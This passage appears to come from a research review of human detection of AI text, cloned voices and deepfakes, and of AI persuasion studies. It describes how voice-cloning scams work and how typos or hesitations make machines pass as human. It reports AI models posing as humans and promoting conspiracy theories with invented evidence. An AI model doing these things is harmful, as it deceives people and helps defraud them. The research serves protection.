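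The judges also had less to read. In a typical chat they saw about four messages from each witness, none longer than 300 characters. Each judge decided alone, whereas a vote of five readers can correct for something one of them misses. Jones and Bergen could also have missed a few very good judges, because each person judged only four games, too few to separate skill from luck. If all 284 had guessed at random, about 18 would have got every game right.

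People can get better at this task even with short texts. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Half the participants found out after each pair whether they had been right, and both their accuracy and their calibration improved. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. In everyday life people seldom find out whether a stranger's message came from a machine, so they have little chance to learn which cues mislead them.

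### How the cues have changed

Before ChatGPT existed, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to detect machine-written professional, hospitality and dating profiles, and could not. Participants were 5% more likely to call a profile machine-written if it had grammatical problems, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be machine-written. They also took first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human writer.

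People tended to make the same mistakes for the same reasons, so their answers were not random, according to an article on the study by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. These shared mistakes make a whole population easier to fool. Jakesch and colleagues used the participants' judgments to select machine-written profiles that would seem especially human. People judged 65.7% of these to be written by humans, a higher share than for the profiles that humans had written.

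People in that study took bad grammar as a sign of a machine, whereas judges in the later chat experiments took typos as a sign of a person and suspected witnesses whose grammar was too perfect. People may have updated their mental models as they got used to chatbots' polished prose, but it is risky to infer a trend, because people expect different things of a profile and a quick message, and Russell and colleagues' non-experts still associated bad grammar with machines in 2025. The belief that typos indicate a person is also easy to exploit, since a machine will make typos if instructed to.

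Studies from 2026 tested people on other kinds of writing. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked people to distinguish human from AI advice about diabetes and back pain, and found little evidence that they could. Neither living with the condition nor training in recognizing AI text had an effect. The type of condition did, and the cues people used tended to be less reliable for diabetes. People who have an illness may be good at judging whether advice about it is sound, but recognizing who wrote it is a different skill.

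People may fail to tell machine text from human text because the two no longer differ, or because people miss the differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations. More than 3,800 people read short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. Each story came with two written answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation could identify the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so the differences had shrunk only a little. People's ability to use those differences, measured by d′ (where zero means guessing), fell much more.

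| Machine that wrote the answer | Asked to find the AI's answer | Asked to find the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

People recognized GPT-4 by its longer answers. GPT-5's answers were much closer to human length. The remaining differences were mainly in punctuation and typos, and people made only modest use of these. Someone who had learned to spot GPT-4 by the length of its answers would have needed a new cue for GPT-5.

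The two questions in the table have the same solution, because finding the AI's answer also identifies the human's, but people did better when they were looking for the machine. Frequent chatbot users had an advantage only when looking for GPT-5's answer, which suggests that familiarity with chatbots helps people recognize a machine more than a person. Jones and Bergen's judges had to say which witness was human, which may have made their task harder, although Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the same difference appears in live chats.

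Zhao and colleagues also compared people's explanations with the features that predicted their choices. People's explanations matched those features better than GPT-5's explanations matched the features that predicted its own choices as a judge. This gives some support for treating the Turing judges' stated reasons as evidence of how they decided.

### Longer chats, newer models and people with no reason to suspect

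Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute chats. They recruited 205 online workers, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per chat. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. Online workers had picked LLaMa-3.1 65% of the time in the five-minute games, but a fall of that size could easily be chance.

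Other studies also give little support to the idea that a machine will slip up if a conversation goes on long enough. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between the length of a chat and how easy it was to judge. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used simulated group discussions, length had no significant effect on whether people could spot the human discussion. None of this research covers the weeks or months over which a fraudster might court a victim, when a machine would have to keep a life story consistent.

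AI companies have since released more capable models than any in these experiments, but new models will not necessarily score higher on a Turing test. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had against the same kind of judges, perhaps because the chats were longer or because the researchers had not chosen the persona with GPT-5 in mind. A model's success depends heavily on how well its instructions match what people expect of a human.

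The judges also knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine. This gave them an advantage over someone who meets a stranger online, because they were already suspicious and had a real person to compare the machine with. They could also ask odd or rude questions without worrying about causing offense. Hager and colleagues point out that such questions may draw out more clues than ordinary conversation would. But the format forced judges to call one witness human even when neither convinced them. Someone outside the experiment can stop replying, or check who the other person is without relying on their messages.

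## Cloned voices and generated faces

Judges in a Turing test talk to strangers. On the phone, people often decide who is calling after a word or two because they recognize the voice, which software can now copy.

### The family-emergency call

The FTC (2023), the American consumer protection agency, described a typical scam call. A grandparent answers the phone and hears a panicked grandson say he has wrecked the car, is in jail and needs money. The grandparent has heard of such scams, but the voice sounds just like the grandson's.

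To make this call, a criminal needs a recording of the grandson, perhaps from a video he posted online. Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress* (2026) puts the amount of audio needed at a few seconds, and *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026), from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, puts it at less than a minute. The software needs so little because it has already learned how people speak from other recordings. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) explains the steps. One part of the system turns the recording into a numerical description of the voice. Another combines that description with the text the caller types and works out how the words should sound, and a third turns the result into audio.

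The criminal also needs a phone number, a few facts about the family and a story. According to the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, callers say the matter is urgent and must stay secret, and may bring in a fake lawyer or police officer. Secrecy keeps the grandparent from phoning the boy's parents. If a "lawyer" takes over the call, the criminal needs only a sentence or two in the cloned voice.

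The family-emergency scam exploits the belief that a familiar voice proves who is calling. That belief used to be reliable because few strangers could imitate a particular relative's voice. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. The scam depends mainly on whether people mistake a clone for someone they know, but most research has measured whether they can tell that a voice is AI-generated.

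*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested voice cloning under more realistic conditions, with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice that appeared to come from a number they trusted. The combination of voice and number was highly persuasive, but seven calls are too few to show how often it would work.

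Criminals can run this scam without cloning a voice. Montgomery County's *Family member kidnapped or in distress scam* lists an April 2012 FBI warning about "the grandparent scam." Several readers who commented on the FTC's 2023 alert said they had received calls from someone who sounded just like their grandchild. But a frightened person on a poor line might mistake any young man's sobbing for a grandson's, so these reports cannot show how many callers use cloned voices.

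The same problem affects a Starling Bank survey which found that AI voice-cloning scams had targeted 28% of UK adults. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* cites this figure, but people who get such a call can rarely know what produced the voice. Official complaints don't give a reliable count either, because victims who never suspected AI will not mention it. DeltaPlex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI* reports that the FBI received more than 9,000 AI-related complaints in the first seven months of 2025, but these covered almost every kind of fraud. People who have heard a lot about perfect clones may overestimate how common they are, and may also be less wary of a caller who cries "Grandma, it's me" without using a clone.

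### Can listeners hear the difference?

For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 22 American adults the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 scam calls. They wrote four scripts, about a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win and a game-show prize. Two men and two stock AI voices from a commercial service each performed two of the scripts, each script once calmly and once urgently. The AI voices did not imitate anyone in particular. After each clip, participants answered "AI", "human" or "unsure" and gave their reasons.

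Listeners got six of the 16 clips right on average, or 37.5%, and their d′ was close to zero, so they could not tell the AI voices from the human ones. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

The 37.5% accuracy that Bhatti and colleagues call worse than guessing counts "unsure" as wrong, though someone flipping a coin would never answer "unsure". Their figures for individual clips imply that participants gave this answer between 11% and 21% of the time. When participants chose between human and AI, they were therefore right 42% to 47% of the time, much closer to chance.

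More than a third of the reasons the researchers coded concerned irregular speech, such as filler words, hesitations, pauses and audible breaths. Participants took these as signs of a human, much as Turing test judges did with typos. They also trusted voices that expressed emotion and distrusted ones that sounded flat or too smooth. They usually judged one of the AI voices, "Matt", to be human when it sounded urgent and AI when it sounded calm. A few people reasoned about the caller instead of the voice, and answered "AI" because they thought banks use automated systems.

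The cues failed partly because the researchers wrote "uh" and "um" into the scripts, so the human and the machine hesitated in the same places. Hesitations therefore couldn't help listeners tell the two apart, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would help in ordinary calls. The two men were also reading somebody else's words aloud, which may be why they sometimes sounded flat enough to pass for machines. But a criminal can type "um" into a script too, so the result is still relevant to fraud.

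The study is also tiny, and a different pair of voices might have given a different result. The other AI voice, "Michael", passed as human in all four of its clips, and participants never clearly recognised the man who read the same scripts. Individual scores ranged from 2 to 14. If all 22 participants had guessed between human and AI every time, there would be less than a 5% chance of anyone scoring 14 or more, so at least one may have had a real ability to tell them apart. Cybersecurity training didn't seem to help, as the nine people who had taken part in a training programme got 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

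Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,100 American adults, each of whom heard or read a single call. A summary of the results, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that listeners correctly identified AI callers 70% of the time. That is far higher than in Bhatti and colleagues' study, but the listeners recognised human callers only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the call. If everyone who failed to recognise a human answered "AI", d′ was between about −0.2 and 0.4, so the 70% mostly reflects a tendency to suspect any caller of being AI. People who often used AI were no better at identifying it than people who never did.

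Heiding and colleagues also asked whether people would do what the caller wanted. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might. The figure was highest, at 36%, for a call in which a cloned voice played a sister in distress. This does not show how many people would actually pay, because the 36% includes those who were unsure, and participants heard a prepared recording instead of a call from their own sister. It also does not show how much the cloning contributed, because the story was unusually emotional. A charity appeal in a human voice reached 33%.

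The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, regardless of whether they thought the voice was human or AI. People therefore can't rely on recognizing an AI voice to keep them safe, since they may notice that it sounds artificial and still go along with the request. The researchers think the main danger is that automated calls are cheap. They estimate that a scammer who paid human callers US wages would lose $27 an hour, but would make between $1 and $3 an hour with three of the six AI systems.

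### Video agents and portraits

People seem to do much better on live video. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, arranged video calls between 200 people and AI agents that combined an LLM with an artificial face and voice. The researchers did not tell participants they would be talking to an AI, and instructed the agents to pose as humans. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had.

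Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement, followed by tone of voice and odd facial expressions. Some noticed lips that did not match the words. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, whereas people speaking English to each other take about a quarter of a second.

The 80.5% is probably too high. The researchers revealed that the partner was an AI before asking people how long they had taken to realise it, so some participants may have convinced themselves that they had known all along. One person who chose "over 5 minutes" then described cues that were present from the start. The study also could not count false alarms, which were very common among Heiding and colleagues' listeners, because every call was with an AI agent.

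Hindsight may not explain the whole difference from Bhatti and colleagues' result, because the two groups had different evidence. Barrington and colleagues' participants could watch a moving face and test how it responded, while Bhatti and colleagues' participants heard a few seconds of recorded sound. A criminal on the phone doesn't need a face, and can avoid most of the delay by using voice conversion, in which a person listens and replies while software changes their voice. Recognizing a video agent in ten seconds is therefore poor preparation for a phone call in a relative's cloned voice.

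People can also be good at recognising AI-generated faces in still pictures. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults correctly judged about 85% of portraits. Two popular image generators had made the fakes in July 2025 as versions of real photographs. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. More confident people also tended to be more accurate, though the relationship was moderate.

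This test was easier than spotting fakes online, because participants first practised on four pictures and learned the answers, then saw only clean portraits, half of which were real. Still, people in earlier studies could not tell faces made by an older type of generator from photographs, so newer images are not necessarily harder to recognise. AI models can help with this task but also make mistakes. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored adults in their twenties, while Claude Fable 5 identified every fake but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as fake.

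### What people say about their own ability

A survey by Australia's Commonwealth Bank seems to show that people are badly overconfident about spotting deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated imitations, usually of a person's face or voice. The bank questioned 1,988 Australians in September 2025 and published the results in *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026). In the survey, 89% were confident they could spot an AI-generated scam, but the success rate at telling real images from AI-generated ones was only 42%.

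The 42% is ambiguous because the bank describes it in two ways. In one place it says Australians were right 42% of the time, which would be worse than guessing. In another it says 42% of people could tell the images apart. Comparing that second figure with chance requires knowing how many images people saw and how many they had to get right, and the bank gives neither number. If a person had to label two images correctly, for example, guessing would produce a pass rate of 25%, and 42% would be clearly better.

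The bank illustrates the test with faces from a 2022 study. They are the older type of generated face that people find hard to tell from photographs. If the survey used the same faces, that may explain why its participants did much worse than those in Kim and colleagues' study.

The two percentages also concern different abilities. Someone could fail to recognise a generated face and still recognise a scam, because a scam also involves a request for money and often a suspicious link or a demand for secrecy. The survey would have measured calibration better if it had asked people how sure they were about each image.

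Other surveys find that most people lack confidence. Quinn's *Too Authentic to be Synthetic* cites one by the security company McAfee, in which 70% of 7,000 people were not confident that they could tell a cloned voice from a real one. Wording could explain much of the gap. The bank's 89% were confident "to some extent", which includes people who are only slightly confident. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 30 are very confident, 59 slightly confident and 11 not at all. A survey that counts the slightly confident as confident could report that 89% are confident, while one that counts them as not confident could report that 70% are not.

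But the surveys also asked about different things, in different countries. Researchers would have to put both versions to similar groups of people to find out how much the wording matters. General questions may not reveal much anyway. In Bhatti and colleagues' experiment, nearly half the participants were "very confident" about at least five clips, yet more than half said their confidence had fallen by the end.

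### What people expect an AI voice to sound like

Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, studies people's beliefs about how AI sounds. He told Quinn that people expect it to sound "robotic, American, and quite stilted". Many Scots have struggled with phone systems that could not understand them, and Kirk suspected that Scots would not expect a machine to speak like someone from their own town.

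In his first study, *Eh?* (2025), people tried to tell human voices from AI-altered ones, speaking either standard Scottish English or Dundonian, the dialect of Dundee. One test sentence was "The doag had fev puppies." A mostly Scottish group of 100 did slightly better than chance, scoring 57% according to Dundee Culture, while 100 people from southern and eastern England scored 52%. Both groups tended to answer "human", but the Scottish group did so mainly for Dundonian and the English group more evenly across both ways of speaking. If the altered Dundonian voices had simply been more realistic, the English listeners should have shown the same pattern, so the difference supports Kirk's idea that expectations matter.

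The AI voices in this research were human recordings that software had altered, so a person had supplied the dialect. The study therefore does not show that a foreign fraudster could easily produce convincing Dundonian. Sun and colleagues note that voice conversion does not reliably reproduce accents.

In *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, Kirk (2026) then tested whether a short message could change what people expect. In two experiments with 150 people each, a message explaining that AI can convincingly produce Scottish accents and dialects made listeners less likely to answer "human". A message that only warned them about AI deception had no measurable effect. The warning may have failed because people who think AI voices sound American have no reason to apply it to a Dundonian one.

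According to Abertay University, the messages made listeners more cautious but no better at telling real voices from synthetic ones. Quinn writes that the messages roughly doubled the recognition of synthetic voices. Both can be true, because more suspicious listeners identify more synthetic voices but also mistake more real ones for synthetic. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the listener does next. Phoning a grandson back takes a minute, but hanging up on him and doing nothing could leave him stranded.

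Teaching people to listen more carefully has not worked much better. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73% of fake voices. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

### Glitches, call-backs and safe words

Official advice has included both looking or listening for flaws in the fake and confirming the caller's identity without relying on the voice. The second did not simply replace the first, since the FTC was already telling people "Don't trust the voice" in March 2023 and advising them to call the relative on a number they knew. Two months later, Los Angeles County DCBA (2023), the county's consumer affairs department, also recommended a family code word.

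The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) came later than both but mixed the two kinds of advice. It recommended using a secret word and hanging up to verify the caller, but also told people to look for distorted hands, unrealistic teeth and inaccurate shadows, and to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. More recent campaigns rely less on detection. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Human vs AI* asks visitors to pick out a real voice, tells those who succeed that they may have been lucky, and recommends a safe word.

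Advice to look for flaws in fakes goes out of date because developers work to remove those flaws. Distorted hands were a useful clue only while image generators drew hands badly, and someone who still relies on them may take a well-drawn hand as proof that a picture is real. The advice can also make people doubt genuine calls, since a bad connection can make anyone sound metallic. Better cloning software does not weaken checks such as calling back, which depends on who answers the relative's phone, or asking for a safe word, which depends on what the caller knows.

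They can still fail for other reasons.

| Check | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back | The right person answers a known number | Nobody answers, or the number came from the scammer |
| Safe word | Only the family knows it | The family never chose one, somebody forgets it, or it leaks |
| Personal question | A stranger could not answer it | The answer is on social media |

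The number matters most when the caller claims to represent an organisation. The FBI advises people to look up the organisation's contact details themselves, but it has also warned that criminals impersonate its own complaint centre with AI-generated videos and fake websites, so someone who searches for the centre could find the criminals' page. For a bank, the number on the back of a card is safer. CommBank lets customers check through its app whether a caller works for the bank.

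Personal questions are the weakest of these checks. The FTC suggests asking what kind of dog the caller has, but many people post pictures of their dogs. One reader of its 2023 alert pointed out that confirming a correct guess also gives the scammer information. Questions can still expose a careless caller. Another reader asked a caller posing as a grandchild when they had last spoken to Grandma. The caller said two weeks ago, but Grandma had been dead for years.

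The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends choosing a safe word that is not a birthday or a pet's name, never sharing it online and practising its use. In the Commonwealth Bank survey, 74% agreed that they should set up a safe word with their loved ones, but only 20% had done so. People readily agree with sensible suggestions in surveys, but choosing a word means raising an awkward subject with relatives. Two-thirds of respondents had never discussed AI scams with family or friends. Calling back needs no such preparation, so it is more practical advice for most people.

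None of these surveys or experiments measured how often a safe word or a call-back stops a real scam. Either check can also make a genuine call seem fake. A grandson who really is in jail may have lost his phone and be too upset to remember the safe word. In that case, even if the caller asked for secrecy, the FTC advises calling another relative or a friend, who may be able to find out whether the story is true.

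## What people expect of AI persuasion and what it does

People can know that they are talking to a machine and still let it change their minds. Some think of a machine as neutral and treat its arguments as plain information. Others expect it to manipulate them by finding their weak points and choosing its words to match. People may also believe that AI will sway others but not themselves. This is an example of the third-person effect, the tendency to think that the media influence others more than oneself, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named in 1983.

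One person can hold all three beliefs. They might take a chatbot's advice on pensions because they think a machine has nothing to gain, worry that a political party will use chatbots to exploit voters' fears, and feel sure they would recognize any attempt to manipulate them.

The evidence that the public holds these beliefs is best for the belief that machines are neutral, which is close to the machine heuristic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) attributes the fear that AI will have unprecedented influence to academics, policymakers and technologists, who are not typical of the public. The closest research on the third-person effect is *Fears about AI-mediated communication* (Purcell, Dong et al., 2023), which traces such fears to a difference between what people expect of their own use of AI and what they expect of other people's.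 But it concerns AI as a tool for communicating, and someone can distrust how others use such a tool without thinking them more gullible.

### Predictions that nobody has checked

No published study seems to have asked people how far an AI would move their opinion and then measured how far it did. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), participants imagined that a campaign chatbot was trying to change their mind and adapting its arguments to what they told it. Their opinions of such a campaign don't show how effective they expected it to be.

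A proper test would be fairly simple. Suppose 1,000 people are about to talk with a chatbot that argues for a new tax. They first predict how far it will shift their own opinion, and the average participant's, on a 100-point scale. Their predictions average 2 points for themselves and 10 for the average participant, and a comparison with a control group shows that the chatbot shifted opinions by an average of 9. Researchers could not tell which individuals were wrong, because they could not know how each person would have answered without the conversation. But they could tell that the group had underestimated the effect on themselves by 7 points and overestimated the effect on others by only 1.

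Until someone runs this test, the best available check is to compare what each belief implies with what experiments have found.

### The neutral machine

People seem to lower their guard when they think an argument comes from AI. Louise Lu and Zakary Tormala of Stanford University and Adam Duhachek of the University of Illinois Chicago ran four experiments, which Walsh (2025) describes in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* Participants read a message that argued against their view on a policy, such as vaccination. The researchers told some participants that people had written the message and others that AI had, but the text was the same.

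In the first two experiments, people were more receptive when they believed the message came from AI. In the third, they were more willing to share it and to look for more information. In the fourth, they felt less animosity toward the other side.

According to Lu and Tormala, people tend to dismiss an opponent's argument because they assume the opponent is biased, poorly informed and trying to win. They don't have those reasons to dismiss an argument from AI, because they believe AI has no intention to persuade, no inherent bias and access to a wealth of information. Tormala said that all of these beliefs made people more willing to engage with the other side.

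The belief that a chatbot has no intentions is the riskiest of these beliefs. The researchers had prepared each message to argue only one side. Even if a chatbot has no intentions, the company or party that instructed it to argue a case intends to persuade people.

The advantage came from the label rather than the writing. In three surveys by Robb Willer's team, also at Stanford, readers did not know who had written a message, and AI's messages persuaded them about as well as people's did. Openness is only a first step toward agreement, and someone who listens to a fair case from the other side may end up better informed.

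If a chatbot is more persuasive when people believe it is neutral, undermining that belief should make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that messages describing ChatGPT as politically biased reduced its effect on people's misconceptions by up to 28%. People who had read the stronger message also rated the chatbot as less persuasive, although their general trust in AI chatbots fell only slightly. Most of the effect remained, so the chatbot's supposed neutrality was not the only reason it persuaded people.

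The belief may do little harm when nobody has told the chatbot to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue a position were persuasive. Ordinary informational conversations with the same models had no detectable effect on people's views, even in the direction of the models' own measured political leanings.

### Tailored arguments and dense facts

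Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the fear that AI will manipulate people with tailored arguments. They had 19 AI models argue for positions on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

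The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the argument to each participant. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In another, they trained the model on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party. They also built a second model that used all these details to choose the reply most likely to persuade. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

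The choice of strategy mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points on average, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive, as was deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners draw out a person's own experiences. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

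These claims did not have to be true to persuade people, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers took part in the study, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* that this does not mean false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce 25 facts about a narrow policy may run out of reliable ones.

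The connection between facts and persuasion has held up fairly well. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Its effect dropped sharply when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When it was not told to persuade but could present relevant facts, belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the usual instructions.

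However, an instruction to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same wording as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues and found no overall benefit. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 won over 12.7% of people instead of 17.1%. Newer models may already use many facts without being asked, in which case the instruction would add less.

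Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found a form of manipulation that needs no knowledge of the individual. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and made a small model that anyone can download as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. People who worry only about what a chatbot knows about them will overlook that it may have been trained on what persuaded other people.

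Tailoring can still matter for other kinds of decision. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that sensible investors could put in any order, and assigned the AI a ranking to argue for. When the AI framed its case around participants' backgrounds and values, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Matching the AI's speaking style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

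A person's circumstances directly affect which investments suit them, since someone who needs the money next year has good reason to avoid risk. Their age and party affiliation may be less useful to a chatbot that is trying to persuade them about a national policy. None of these experiments tested a chatbot with access to years of someone's private conversations, which would reveal far more about that person's weak points than a questionnaire does.

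### A contest with canvassers and champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

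To help the humans persuade well, the researchers offered the best persuaders in most groups up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the policies they expected to argue best.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the topics a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
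| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had shifted people's views, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

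Much of the AI's lead came from writing faster and at greater length. It answered within a second and wrote 294 words per reply, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI lost its lead but still matched the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world.

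In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p.

The contest took place entirely in writing, which suits a language model. Canvassers and debaters normally speak, and here they could not use tone of voice or facial expression. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the result does not show that a chatbot would beat a friend or a family doctor. Participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and people who would refuse such a conversation may react differently.

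When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. They also could not detect an effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

One might expect an AI that persuades by supplying facts to do better when the facts support its position. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against it. The table shows how much participants' belief changed in the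 first three experiments, which used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Up 13.6 points | Down 12.1 points |
| Standard | Up 11.9 points | Down 12.9 points |
| Standard, with an instruction to use accurate arguments | Up 4.6 points | Down 11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it, although fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first experiment, however, large shifts in belief favored the truth, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

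People also liked the AI more when it misled them. In the first experiment, people it had argued into a theory rated it 6.2 out of 10 for giving them new information, compared with 5.1 among those it had argued out of one. The misled group rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. They did not see it as more biased than the other group did.

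The AI may have seemed more collaborative when it argued for a theory because participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so it was agreeing with them rather than challenging their judgment. It may also have seemed more informative because invented evidence is bound to be new to the listener. More than a quarter of its checkable claims were clearly false when it argued for a theory, compared with 12% when it argued against one. People who judge a chatbot by how much they learned from it will therefore sometimes prefer one that invents evidence.

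Instructing the AI to be accurate reduced the harm by about two-thirds. The AI still raised belief in the theories when only 6% of its claims were clearly false, which suggests that it could mislead people with a selection of mostly true statements. GPT-5.2, a newer model in the experiments, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

The effect was reversible. After the first experiment, the AI corrected its false claims and told participants that it had misled them, and their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. Someone running a misleading chatbot outside a laboratory would not correct its claims afterward. The misleading conversations also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas the conversations against conspiracy theories had a large positive effect. People may be slower to repeat a new belief in public than to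 report it in a survey.

### Noticing influence without resisting it

A person who thinks that AI persuades only other people may be relying on their ability to notice attempts to persuade them. This protects them only if they do notice and if noticing helps them resist.

People often miss the most important warning sign, that the claims are false. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

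Repeated experience with an AI assistant does not necessarily teach people whether to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer tricky questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. For some people, the assistant argued for the right answer in the early conversations. For others, it always argued for the wrong one. People who were told the correct answer after each conversation later followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the helpful one persuaded them no more often.

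Students in an earlier test had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. Many people who ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or a tax rule also have little knowledge to check its answer against, and they may not find out for months whether it was right.

Participants in Rahman and colleagues' stock experiment recognised that the AI had tailored its argument to them and reported that it had influenced them more, but they still moved toward its ranking. Their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and likeability did not detectably change, so a company that relied on user ratings would not have detected the influence. Participants who disagreed most with the AI at the start rated its advice as less correct than others did, yet moved further toward it, partly because they had further to move.

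It can be reasonable to follow an argument even after noticing its purpose. A tailored argument can be good, and all the possible stock rankings were defensible. An explicit warning may not make much difference. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted persuasion best, and Rahman and colleagues' exploratory results suggest that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence. So someone who says "it wouldn't work on me" could be right. We would need the missing prediction study to find out whether the people who say this are the ones who resist.

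### Covert persuasion

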